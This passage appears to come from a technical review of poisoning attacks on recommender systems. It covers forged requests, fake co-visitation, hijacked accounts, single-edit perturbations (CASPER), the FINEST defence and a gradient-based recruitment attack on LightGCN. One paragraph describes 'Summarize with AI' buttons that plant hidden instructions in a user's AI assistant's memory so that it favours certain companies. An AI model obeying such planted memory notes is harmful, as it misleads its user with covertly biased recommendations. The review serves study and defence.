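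Amazon kept each visitor's recently viewed products and latest search in browser cookies instead of in a profile on its servers. One forged product view or search could change what the visitor's home page recommended. The attack succeeded about 78% of the time on average for the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories, but it worked less well for obscure products. A forged search replaced the visitor's previous one, the only case in the study where an attack replaced part of a user's history. Xing and colleagues did not alter purchase histories because doing so could have unintended consequences.

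### Effects on other users

These experiments show that an outsider could add false entries to real users' histories on live services and change what those users saw. Xing and colleagues measured every effect on the altered accounts and describe the polluted results as visible only to individual victims, so the experiments do not show that the services learned from the false entries and changed anyone else's recommendations.

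Xing and colleagues uploaded two of their own videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, which gave each video between 65 and 70 views. They then forged a viewing of the first video on new accounts, and YouTube recommended the second. New accounts without the forged viewing never received that recommendation. This is only weak evidence about whether forged viewings affect other users, because the untouched accounts had no history. YouTube was unlikely to recommend the second video to them even if it had learned from the forged viewings. A better test would have forged many viewings of the pair, then checked whether YouTube recommended the second video to untouched accounts that had watched the first.

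The preparation for that experiment may have been a small case of poisoning. The volunteers watched the two videos so that YouTube would associate them, and the association then affected accounts outside the group. If forged requests had added those views to unsuspecting users' histories, this would have been interaction modification that affected others. However, YouTube may have linked the two videos because they came from the same channel. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, later found that YouTube favoured recommendations from the same publisher.

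### False visit pairs

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, changed what other people saw on live services without altering any victim's history. Their scripts repeatedly opened a target item and another item, called the anchor, in the same browser session. They did this to get the target into the list that everyone sees beside the anchor, under headings such as "People who viewed this also viewed".

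The attack relies on how such lists rank items. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people visited items $i$ and $j$ together, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their total visits, the similarity of the two items is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}.$$

According to the companies' publications, YouTube used $f = w_i w_j$ and Amazon used $f = \sqrt{w_i w_j}$. With YouTube's version, the ranking beside anchor $j$ depends only on $w_{jt}/w_t$, the share of the target's visits that were paired with the anchor. A new video that a script always opens together with $j$ has a share of 1, the highest possible, and can enter the list as soon as it passes YouTube's minimum popularity. If the script divides its visits equally among ten anchors, each share falls to 0.1, which may be too low to outrank the videos already listed. Yang and colleagues chose anchors by weighing their popularity against the number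 of false visits each would need, but their formula scores each anchor separately and doesn't account for this dilution.

The attack ran for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On YouTube, with about 2,400 false pairs every 12 hours, the average target appeared beside more than 200 other videos. Those videos had over 600,000 combined past views, but nobody measured how many people then saw the target. Changes took one to two days to appear, so these services were updating their recommendations quickly. The attack was less effective elsewhere. The target appeared beside just over 20 restaurants on Yelp and about 15 profiles on LinkedIn.

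The attack also worked on personal recommendations. Yang and colleagues created 25 YouTube accounts as victims, with ordinary viewing histories. As the number of false pairs grew, the target appeared in more of these accounts' recommendations, although the attack added nothing to their histories.

This attack is closer to fake-user injection than to interaction modification. Yang and colleagues registered fake accounts for eBay and Yelp. For LinkedIn they used five "actual user accounts" but did not say whose they were. The attack cannot remove visits that real people made, so it can demote an item only by promoting several others above it.

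Yang and colleagues argue that request forgery is hard to carry out at scale. The attack reaches only people who open a page containing it, although Xing and colleagues had pointed out that a popular page could reach many.

Zhang and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. An attacker who controls a public Wi-Fi router or a proxy server can alter unencrypted web pages in transit so that users' browsers visit items the attacker has chosen. The false visits come from many real people, some of them logged in. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the effects with their own accounts and scripts. The table shows how many targets appeared beside their anchors after repeated paired visits.

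| Service | Anonymous visits, effect for everyone | Logged-in visits, effect for the same account |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68 of 100 (average of nine accounts) |
| 360 App Market (Chinese app store) | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao (Chinese shopping site) | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

On YouTube, changing an account's own recommendations was much easier than changing everyone's. The pattern was reversed on Taobao in a separate test. Zhang and colleagues added items to one user's history and checked that user's home page. None of the 50 targets appeared, even though paired visits had changed some of the lists that all shoppers see.

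In another YouTube test, nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in each of 100 pairs. Fifteen targets then appeared beside their anchors for everyone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that new entries in logged-in users' histories can change what strangers see on a live service. But the researchers owned the accounts and only simulated the forgery. They also report no comparison with untreated pairs, so some of the 15 targets may have appeared without any attack. The difference between the 15 and the 7 from anonymous visits is small enough to be chance.

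### Defences against forged requests

Xing and colleagues suggested a standard defence in which the site puts a secret token in its own pages and accepts only requests that return it. Another site's page cannot read the token, so its forged requests fail. They noted that this defence also makes it harder for the service to collect data about what users do on other sites.

Changes in browsers would also make the 2013 attacks much harder now, though how hard depends on the service and the browser. Since 2020, Chrome has by default withheld a site's cookies from background requests made by another site's page. Safari has blocked such third-party cookies altogether since the same year, and since 2022 Firefox has kept a separate set of cookies for each site a person visits. A service can opt out of Chrome's default, for example to recognise people who watch its videos on other sites. Most websites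 now use encryption, which prevents the page tampering that Zhang and colleagues described.

AI assistants have created a new version of the problem. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, give the user's assistant hidden instructions to save a lasting note in its memory, such as to recommend a certain company first. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies, a count that includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. The notes are meant for one person's assistant rather than a shared log of interactions.

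### Browser extensions

Tokens and cookie rules do little against malicious code already running in the user's browser. In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security reported on five Chrome extensions, with more than 500,000 installs between them, that posed as tools for customising VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. In each session, the extensions had a 75% chance of subscribing the user to the attacker's groups, so after three sessions about 98% of active users would have been subscribed at least once. They also reset the account's settings every 30 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they manipulated the tokens VKontakte used to prevent request forgery.

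Half a million is about 0.08% of VKontakte's 650 million users. In the IndirectAD experiments, fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users had measurable, though mostly small, effects. The extensions therefore reached enough people to matter by the standards of poisoning research, even if some people installed more than one. According to TechRadar's *Over half a million VKontakte accounts hijacked using malicious Chrome extensions*, the attacker's groups had 1.4 million members. It is unclear how many of them the extensions added, or whether the extra subscriptions led VKontakte to recommend the groups to other users.

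Extensions also let an attacker change plans. They update automatically, so the attacker could send new code to every victim at once, according to Koi's researchers, whom Underhill (2026) quotes in *Malicious Chrome Extensions Hijack 500,000 VK Accounts in Stealth Campaign*. The attacker could use the same half-million browsers to follow one group this month and promote a different one the next.

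### Stolen logins

An attacker can also log in as the user. In late 2015, hackers took 99 million usernames and passwords from other websites and tried them on Taobao. Fortune's *Hackers Just Attacked 20 Million Alibaba Users' Accounts* (2016) reported that 20.59 million matched Taobao accounts, about one in 20 of the annual active buyers on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites. The hackers used compromised accounts to place fake orders, which raise a seller's ranking. This closely resembles interaction modification because it adds false purchases to real accounts to influence other shoppers. Alibaba blocked the vast majority of the login attempts, and the number of accounts that actually placed orders is unknown. If only 1% of the matching accounts had been usable, the hackers would still have had about 206,000 accounts.

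Ruizhi Huasheng, a marketing company in Beijing, allegedly used stolen login cookies to get into people's accounts without passwords. Sixth Tone's *Six Arrested Over Hacking Their Way to Internet Fame* (2018) reported that a program on telecom companies' servers had collected the cookies. Users of the social networks WeChat and Weibo found that their accounts were following others without their input, and followed them again after the users had unfollowed them. Users of Taobao and the video app Douyin reported similar problems. Caixin Global's *Up to 3 Billion Pieces of User Data Stolen* (2018) reported that up to 3 billion pieces of data were stolen from 96 companies, which is a count of stolen records rather than altered accounts.

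The least certain case is from Spotify, where users began to find plays by unknown artists in their listening histories in late 2018. Griffin (2019), in *The mystery tracks being 'forced' on Spotify users*, reported that one of these artists, Bergenulo Five, had nearly 60,000 streams from users of the music-tracking site Last.fm alone. A security graduate whose account was affected suspected that access tokens, which let one service act on a user's account at another, had been used. Facebook had announced a theft of such tokens in September 2018, but Facebook and Spotify both denied a connection. Fortune (2019) reported that weak passwords were another possible explanation. Spotify denied that accounts had been hacked and never explained the plays. It removed the artists after detecting abnormal streaming of their songs, so the campaign could be detected from activity on the songs even though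 the plays came from real accounts.

### Adding, deleting and replacing

Nearly all of the documented changes added something. The table separates what each route has done from what it could do in principle.

| Route | Documented changes | Could it delete or replace entries? | Documented scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged requests | Added views and searches; replaced the latest search on Amazon | Only if the site accepts a forged request to do so | 22 volunteers on YouTube |
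| Tampering with unencrypted pages | Added visits | Same limit as forged requests | Researchers' own accounts |
| Browser extensions | Added group subscriptions; reset settings | Yes, where the user can | Over 500,000 installations |
| Stolen passwords | Added orders | Yes, where the user can | 20.59 million matching accounts, unknown number used |
| Stolen login cookies | Added follows and restored deleted ones | Yes, where the user can | Unknown number of accounts |
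| Stolen access tokens | None confirmed | Depends on the permissions the user granted | None confirmed |

Even full control of an account may not be enough to delete training data. A shopper can cancel a follow but usually can't erase a completed order from the shop's records, and a service may hide a deleted viewing from the user while keeping the event in its log. In the worked example, replacing B with T worked because the operator retrained on a log that no longer contained B. None of these cases shows an attacker removing an interaction from a live service's training log. An attacker doesn't need to break into the accounts of users who take part willingly, whether for a voucher or to help an artist they like, but those users can also delete only what the service allows.

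## Changing one interaction in the training data

Researchers can edit the training log itself in an experiment, which no attacker on a live service is known to have done. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022), Oh, Ustun and colleagues changed one interaction of one user and measured how far everyone's recommendations moved. Their attack is untargeted, meaning that it has no target item and succeeds if the lists change, whatever they change to.

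### Two training runs that differ in one record

The four datasets hold music plays from LastFM, visits to places from Foursquare, posts to Reddit communities and edits to Wikipedia pages. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on how to reduce the problem, gives the sizes of three of them. LastFM has 980 users and 1.29 million interactions, Foursquare has 2,106 users and 192,602 interactions, and Reddit has 4,675 users and 134,489 interactions.

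All four models are sequential recommenders. The LSTM processes a user's history one event at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. LatentCross works similarly but also uses context, such as the time of each event. TiSASRec weighs each earlier event in the history, taking into account the time gaps between events. JODIE keeps a list of numbers for each user and each item, and updates both lists whenever a user and an item interact.

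The researchers trained a model on the original log and used it to rank the catalogue for every test interaction. They then changed one training interaction, retrained the model with the same random seed, and compared the two sets of rankings. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. With the same seed, any difference between the two runs should come from the edit alone.

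Rank list sensitivity is the average similarity between the two rankings over all test interactions:

$$\mathrm{RLS} = \frac{1}{|X_{test}|} \sum_{n \in X_{test}} \mathrm{sim}(R_n, R'_n),$$

where $R_n$ is the ranking before the edit and $R'_n$ the ranking after it. Despite the name, a high score means that the model is not very sensitive, and a score of 1 means that nothing moved. In the 2024 paper the same researchers call it rank list stability.

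### Two measures of similarity

Top-$K$ Jaccard similarity compares only the items at the top of each ranking. It divides the number of items that appear in both top-$K$ lists by the number that appear in either. Suppose a user's top five were A, B, C, D, E before the edit and B, A, C, F, G after it. The lists share three of seven distinct items, so the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43, regardless of the order of A and B.

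Rank-biased overlap does take account of order. For each depth $d$, it works out what share of the first $d$ items the two lists have in common, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{RBO}(R, R') = (1-p) \sum_{d} p^{d-1}\, \frac{|R_{1:d} \cap R'_{1:d}|}{d}.$$

The constant $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the list. The same five items give these values:

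| Depth | Before | After | Items in common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | B, A | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, C | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, F | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | B, A, C, F, G | 3 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the average is 0.67. With $p = 0.9$, the formula gives 0.27, but even two identical lists of five would score only 0.41, because the weights add up to 1 only if the lists are infinitely long. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (Betello, Siciliano and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides by the highest possible score, which gives 0.65 here. The correction matters for short lists but has almost no effect on a ranking of thousands of items.

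### How CASPER picks the interaction

Finding the most disruptive interaction by trial would mean retraining the model for each of more than 170,000 candidates in the Foursquare dataset. CASPER, which Oh and colleagues developed in 2022, avoids this by representing the training interactions as points in a graph. It draws an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next one, and another to the next interaction that anyone has with the same item. It then counts each interaction's descendants, which are all the later interactions that can be reached by following arrows. CASPER changes the interaction with the most descendants, on the theory that a change there will spread furthest.

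Six interactions between three users and three items are enough to show the count.

| Order | User | Item | Arrow to same user's next | Arrow to same item's next | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | A | none | none | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | B | 5 | none | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | C | none | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | C | none | none | 0 |

CASPER would change interaction 2 because it has the most descendants. One arrow runs from it to user 2's later choice of A. Another runs to user 3, who also chose B and then chose C, and an arrow runs from C to user 1. Interaction 1 is older but has only two descendants. Older interactions tend to have more descendants because arrows only run forward in time, but age alone doesn't determine which interaction CASPER changes.

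After choosing the interaction, CASPER can delete it, replace its item with another, or insert a new interaction. Replacement disturbs the rankings most when the new item is the least popular one in the catalogue.

CASPER needs a maximum history length but no access to the model's parameters or outputs. It also needs the whole training log in time order and the ability to alter one particular user's record, usually an old one. Forged requests and malicious extensions mostly add new events, and an event added at the end of the log has no descendants at that point. The insertions that Oh and colleagues simulated in 2024 avoid this by giving the new interaction a timestamp just before an existing one, which would require write access to the service's records. The most disruptive edit by CASPER's measure is therefore also one of the hardest for an outsider to make.

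### What one edit did on Foursquare

Oh and colleagues found some of their largest effects for LatentCross on Foursquare. Each row of the table shows the effect of changing one interaction. The last column rescales the overlap so that shuffled lists, which score about 0.5 before rescaling, score 0.

| Change | Rank-biased overlap | Rescaled, 0 = shuffled, 1 = identical |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.9335 | 0.87 |
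| CASPER's deletion | 0.6662 | 0.33 |
| CASPER's strongest replacement | 0.5193 | 0.04 |

Replacing a single interaction left almost no overlap between the old and new rankings. What this means for users depends on how the overlap measure weights positions in the ranking.

The 2024 paper recommends $p = 0.9$. With that value, two random orderings of Foursquare's 5,597 places would score about 0.002, because the weight falls on the first few dozen positions, where random lists almost never agree. Shuffled lists score 0.5 if every depth counts equally. In that case, the first ten depths carry less than 0.2% of the weight, and the scores in the table mainly reflect the order of thousands of places that no user would scroll to.

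Top-10 Jaccard similarity is closer than overlap to what users would notice. The 2024 paper reports both measures, but for edits to 0.1% of the training interactions rather than to a single interaction. For TiSASRec on LastFM, random deletions gave an overlap of 0.753 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.275, which means about four of the ten recommendations stayed the same. The top ten can therefore mostly change even when the overlap looks fairly high.

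Random deletions changed the model's rankings but barely affected their accuracy, which researchers measure by how high the model ranks the item the user chose next.

Under CASPER's edits, recommendations were least stable for the users whose choices the model already predicted badly. Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024 with another model, BERT4Rec, when they compared the fifth of LastFM users for whom it was least accurate with those for whom it was most accurate. They raise this disparity as a question of fairness. The practical loss may be smaller than the instability suggests, since the edits replace one poor list with another for these users.

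### Near ties

Part of the explanation is that sorting can turn a tiny change in scores into a large change in rank. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, give the example of a vote in which one item has 51% and another 49%, and removing one voter reverses the figures and changes the winner. They point out that many of the top-rated films in Netflix's data have nearly identical averages, so near-ties like this are common.

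A recommender that scores 5,597 places will have many near ties, especially among places with few visits. Near ties would also explain why low-accuracy users have unstable lists, if the model has learned little about them and gives many items similar scores. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

The scores of unrelated users move because all users share the model's parameters. A neural network learns these parameters in thousands of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so a slight difference early on can change the rest of the training. Changing the random seed has the same kind of effect, but it changes far more than one example.

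### Ordinary variation between training runs

The paired design removes variation between seeds, so it cannot show whether an edit changes recommendations more than ordinary retraining would. If two clean runs with different seeds also produced lists with an overlap of 0.67, then CASPER's deletion would change users' lists no more than retraining from scratch already does.

Betello and colleagues measured this variation for two other sequential models. They trained each model twice on the same data with different seeds and compared the top-20 lists. The last column shows the approximate number of shared items, calculated from the Jaccard similarity.

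| Dataset | Model | Jaccard similarity | Items in common, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.569 | 14.5 |
| MovieLens-1M | GRU4Rec | 0.347 | 10.3 |
| MovieLens-100K | SASRec | 0.489 | 13.1 |
| MovieLens-100K | GRU4Rec | 0.413 | 11.7 |
| Foursquare, New York | SASRec | 0.273 | 8.6 |
| Foursquare, New York | GRU4Rec | 0.083 | 3.1 |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | SASRec | 0.267 | 8.4 |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | GRU4Rec | 0.165 | 5.7 |

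Accuracy differed by less than 1% in most of these comparisons and by at most 4.7%. Each row compares only two runs, so the figures could shift with more seeds. Still, changing only the random seed on Foursquare data replaced more than half of each list on average, and about 17 of the 20 items for GRU4Rec on the New York data.

These figures are close to those that Oh and colleagues attribute to edits. In their 2024 experiments, randomly deleting 0.1% of the interactions in their own Foursquare dataset gave TiSASRec, a relative of SASRec, a top-10 similarity of 0.273. SASRec's similarity after a change of seed was also 0.273. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different catalogues and list lengths, but it suggests that much of the reported instability could occur with any retraining.

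In a second experiment, Betello and colleagues held the seed fixed and removed ten interactions from every user's training history. The results for GRU4Rec on the New York data agree with the first experiment. Removing 10,830 interactions, nearly 5% of the total, lowered the similarity to between 0.062 and 0.075, depending on which part of the history they came from, but a change of seed had already lowered it to 0.083. The results for SASRec on MovieLens-1M point the opposite way, because the deletions clearly had an effect beyond that of a new seed. A change of seed left a similarity of 0.569, while removing the ten earliest interactions lowered it to 0.368 and removing the ten latest lowered it to 0.106.

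In the same experiment, Betello and colleagues found that only late removals hurt accuracy, with one accuracy measure falling by 56% for SASRec on MovieLens-1M. This is compatible with the 2022 study, in which Oh and colleagues found that early edits disturb the recommendation lists most. Removing everyone's latest choices takes away the evidence closest to what the model must predict, whereas the effects of a single early edit have more time to spread to other people.

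Some evidence supports CASPER. Its deletion on Foursquare had a much larger effect than a random deletion with the same seed (0.6662 against 0.9335), so the choice of interaction mattered in that case. The score of 0.5193 after the replacement is also lower than one would expect from changing the seed alone. Two independent runs should at least both rank busy places above obscure ones, which would keep their overlap above that of shuffled lists. Settling the question would take several clean runs and several edited ones, all with different seeds, to check whether edited runs differ from clean runs more than clean runs differ from each other. Oh and colleagues released code only for the LSTM, so running this test on LatentCross would require adding that model first.

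The experiment holds everything else fixed. The distinction matters more when operators can't do this, and *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) reports that Google can't in its production systems. Training runs in parallel on many machines, so updates arrive in a slightly different order each time, and the datasets are too large to force a fixed order. Starting from the same parameters doesn't solve the problem. Two models with the same design and data can differ by 20% or more in the engagement they predict for a given item, and more data doesn't shrink the gap. Shamir and Lin describe a user who sees two attractive job adverts, opens one, and can't find the other when repeating the search.

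Retraining from the previous model's parameters, as many services do, would probably reduce the variation between runs, but it would also weaken the effect of a deletion.

The pattern also appears outside recommenders of films and places. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), which covers models that suggest drug molecules for laboratory testing, compared three runs that differed only in their random seed. Average precision on the test data stayed between 0.908 and 0.922, but the models proposed different molecules.

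### Why instability is not control

An attacker who wants to sell something needs to raise one item in many users' lists, which barely affects rank list sensitivity. If an edit put the target item in tenth place for every user and left the rest of the ranking in order, the hit ratio would be 100%, the best possible result for the attacker. Each top-10 list would still share nine items with the original, so their Jaccard similarity would be 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap across Foursquare's whole catalogue, with equal weights, would stay above 0.99, so the recommender would appear very stable by these measures.

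In the opposite case, an edit shuffles every list completely. Any given place would then have a 10 in 5,597 (0.18%) chance of landing in a user's top ten, so about four of the 2,106 users would see it. That is a gain for a place that nobody was being shown and a heavy loss for a popular one, and the attacker cannot choose which users see it.

An attacker might try to exploit this instability by testing many single edits on a surrogate model and keeping one that promotes the target item. But if each edit's effect depends on the details of a particular training run, the chosen edit will work only if the operator's run repeats those details. The attacker doesn't know the operator's seed, and at the scale Shamir and Lin describe, even the operator can't repeat its own run. An edit that works across seeds would have to shift the model in a consistent direction, which is the aim of targeted attacks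 such as the one by Wang and colleagues.

A saboteur who only wants to annoy a service's customers doesn't need to control how their recommendations change. Oh and colleagues mention user dissatisfaction as a possible goal, and recommendation lists that change for no visible reason could cause it. But the attack may add little, because the lists may already change this much each time the service retrains its model.

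### Fine-tuning for stable rankings

FINEST, the remedy that Oh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives an already trained model some further training that rewards it for keeping its rankings. The model first produces a ranking for every training example, and these become the reference lists. In each of 50 further passes through the data, FINEST picks 1% of the interactions at random and deletes each one, replaces its item, or inserts another interaction before it. The model trains on the altered data with its usual objective plus a penalty for departing from the reference lists:

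$$\mathcal{L}_{REG} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max(s_{k+1} - s_k + \lambda_1,\, 0) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(s_{k+K} - s_k + \lambda_2,\, 0).$$

Here $s_k$ is the score the model currently gives to the item at position $k$ of the reference list. The first sum keeps adjacent items in the top $K$ in order, and the second keeps the next $K$ items below them. Both margins, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are 0.1 in the experiments.

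Suppose $K = 2$, the reference list is A, B, C, D, and the scores are now 0.50, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.20. B has overtaken A, which adds 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.15 to the penalty. C is still below A but within the margin, which adds 0.08. D is far enough below B to add nothing. The total penalty is 0.23, and training pushes A back up.

Oh and colleagues tested FINEST against edits to 0.1% of the training interactions, or roughly 170 on Foursquare and more than 1,100 on LastFM. The table gives top-10 Jaccard similarity, averaged over three seeds.

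| Dataset | Model | Random deletions | CASPER's deletions | CASPER's deletions, with FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.200 | 0.519 |
| LastFM | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| LastFM | LSTM | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.335 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.273 | 0.284 | 0.650 |
| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.354 | 0.357 | 0.506 |
| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.168 | 0.114 | 0.217 |

FINEST improved stability in every case. For TiSASRec on Foursquare, the number of recommendations that stayed the same rose from between four and five out of ten to about eight. The LSTM on the same data remained unstable, with fewer than four out of ten staying the same. Two existing methods of adversarial training, which teach a model to stay accurate on altered data, made little difference. FINEST didn't reduce accuracy. On LastFM, all three models included the user's next choice in their top ten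 more often. With BERT4Rec, for example, the share rose from 31.8% to 34.3%.

In three of the table's six rows, CASPER's deletions did no more damage than random ones, which also weakens the case for it as an attack. One possible reason is that the interactions with the most descendants tend to have the same descendants, so deleting a thousand of these interactions does little more damage than deleting the first few. CASPER's advantage may be greatest when the attacker can make only one edit.

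Most of FINEST's benefit comes from the penalty. With BERT4Rec on LastFM, the similarity after CASPER's deletions was 0.316 without fine-tuning and 0.476 with the full method. It was 0.435 without the simulated edits and 0.366 without the penalty. Holding a model to a fixed set of lists should also reduce the variation between seeds, so FINEST could be useful even to operators who face no attacker. Shamir and Lin warn that the model being copied in such anchoring may be an unfavourable one.

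The drawback is more serious if the log is poisoned, because FINEST would preserve the effect of any attacker's edits already in the reference model's training data. Oh and colleagues note a milder version of the problem, which is that some recommendation lists should change. For example, a new user with three interactions should get different recommendations if one of them turns out to be false. The researchers tested FINEST only on sequential recommenders and left other kinds, such as matrix factorisation, to future work.

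Liang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and instead return more than $k$ items when the scores around place $k$ are nearly tied. In the vote with 51% and 49%, their method would return both items before and after the voter is removed. They prove that if removing one data point rarely moves the scores by as much as a chosen threshold, the sets returned before and after will rarely share fewer than $k$ items.

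However, "rarely" is an average over all the data points, and CASPER searches for the exceptions. The guarantee covers a deliberately chosen deletion only if no single deletion can move the scores that far. This is true of simple vote counts but unproven for a neural recommender. A service that shows only ten items would also still have to choose among the tied items.

Neither defence addresses promotion directly. The penalty in FINEST applies only to items near the top of the reference lists, about 200 in the experiments. It doesn't cover an obscure target item, so it would not stop that item from rising above all of those top items.

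## Persuading a few real users to choose a target item

An attacker can also add interactions to real users' histories by asking the users to make them. In the attack that Wang and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in 2023, a seller picks a few users of a service and persuades each of them, for example with a voucher, to choose an unpopular item. Each persuaded user adds one interaction, so the edit budget equals the number of touched users. The seller hopes that the service will then recommend the item to people who were not contacted.

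Some users are far more useful to the seller than others, and which ones depends on how the recommender passes information between users. Wang and colleagues designed their attack specifically for the recommender LightGCN.

### How LightGCN averages over the graph

He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, treat the interaction matrix as a graph, in which every user and every item is a point and every interaction is a link between two points. Each point starts with its own list of numbers, $\mathbf{e}^{(0)}$, usually 64 of them. These starting lists are the only parameters that training adjusts. The model then passes the lists along the links in several rounds, called layers. In each layer, a user's new list is a weighted sum of the lists of the items that the user has chosen, and an item's new list is a weighted sum of the lists of its users:

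$$\mathbf{e}_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_u} \frac{\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|}\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_i|}}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_u$ is the set of items linked to user $u$, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ the set of users linked to item $i$. After one layer, a user's list reflects the user's own items. After two layers, it also reflects other people who chose those items, and after three, it reflects those people's other items. LightGCN averages the starting list with the results of all the layers, usually three. The score $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the inner product of user $u$'s average and item $i$'s average. Training uses the BPR penalty.

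He and colleagues created this design by removing parts from NGCF, an earlier and more complicated model. On Gowalla, the log of visited places, the simpler model's top 20 suggestions included 18.3% of the places that users went on to visit, compared with 15.7% for NGCF. Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici reproduced the original findings in *LightGCN* (2023), and Xie and colleagues still used the model in their 2026 experiments.

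The square roots matter to an attacker because they make a link count for less when either end has many links. If the target has 20 interactions, its link to a user with 10 has a weight of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. Its link to a user with 1,000 has a weight of 0.007. He and colleagues derive a similar rule for the influence that one user, $v$, has on another, $u$, after two layers:

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \sum_{i\ \text{shared}} \frac{1}{d_i}.$$

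Here $d$ is the number of links a user or item has, and the sum is over the items both users have chosen.

In the worked example with five users, users 1 and 5 share only item A, which is in four users' histories. User 1 has two items and user 5 has one, so user 1's influence on user 5 is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}$, or 0.18. If user 1 had 50 items and still shared only A, the influence would fall to 0.04. A good recruit for the seller therefore shares niche items with many potential customers and has few other items.

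### Choosing users by gradient

Wang and colleagues express the seller's goal as a number to make as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{u} \Big[ \lambda \log \sigma(\hat{y}_{ut}) \; - \; (1-\lambda) \sum_{j \in \Omega_u,\, j \ne t} \log \sigma(\hat{y}_{uj}) \Big].$$

$\Omega_u$ is the list that user $u$ currently receives. The first term rewards a high score for the target $t$, and the second rewards low scores for the items already on the list. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms and is 0.5 in the experiments.

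There are about $10^{45}$ ways to choose 12 of Gowalla's 29,858 users, so Wang and colleagues use a common approximation that lets the 0/1 cells take fractional values. They calculate the derivative of $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ with respect to the cell for each missing link, then set the $\Delta$ cells with the largest positive derivatives to 1.

The attack chooses users in a single step, which has two weaknesses. First, a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but the attack changes a cell from 0 to 1. Second, the attack picks all the users together, so it may choose two people who would reach the same customers. Picking one user at a time and recalculating after each choice would avoid this overlap but would require more computation.

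Gowalla's matrix of 29,858 users and 40,981 items has 1.2 billion cells. Storing one derivative for each would take almost 5 gigabytes at the usual precision. Wang and colleagues calculate derivatives only for the target's column, which has one cell per user. They prove that this column contains the largest derivatives in a one-layer model if the inner product of every user's starting list with every item's is close to 1. A trained recommender is far from meeting this condition because it has to score different items differently, but they report that the result also held in practice for trained models with several layers. The shortcut limits the attack to direct links between users and the target, so it can't find a plan like IndirectAD's, which promotes a second item first.

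### Leaving out users who are out of reach

The sum in $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ covers every user, including people who would never see the target even if the attack went well. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the users for whom $\sigma(\hat{y}_{ut})$ is at least 0.95, which means a score of at least 2.9. This mask only limits whose recommendations the attack tries to change, so the seller can still recruit someone with little interest in the target.

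The attack promoted its targets poorly when the objective included all users, and it improved markedly as the mask's threshold rose towards 0.95. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reduced noise, but the shape of the objective may be another reason. The slope of $\log \sigma(\hat{y})$ is $1 - \sigma(\hat{y})$, which is 19 times as large for a user whose $\sigma(\hat{y})$ is 0.05 as for one whose $\sigma(\hat{y})$ is 0.95. Without the mask, the first term of the objective therefore gives the most weight to the users who are hardest to persuade.

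Shi (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, similarly argues that an attacker wastes fake accounts by aiming at everyone, because each item has its own potential audience and some users are harder to influence than others.

### Results before and after retraining

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Gowalla and on Yelp2018, which has 31,667 users, 38,047 items and 1,561,406 interactions. They chose targets at the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles of popularity and tested each group with two edit budgets. The smaller budget was enough to raise a target's interaction count to that of an item at the 65th percentile, and the larger was enough to raise it to the average. For the least popular targets, the budgets were 7 and 12 edits on Gowalla and 17 and 25 on Yelp2018.

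These budgets are tiny relative to the whole log but large relative to the target's own interaction count. The average Gowalla item has about 25 interactions, so a target that needed 12 more to reach the average had at most 13. The attack therefore increased its count by roughly 90% or more.

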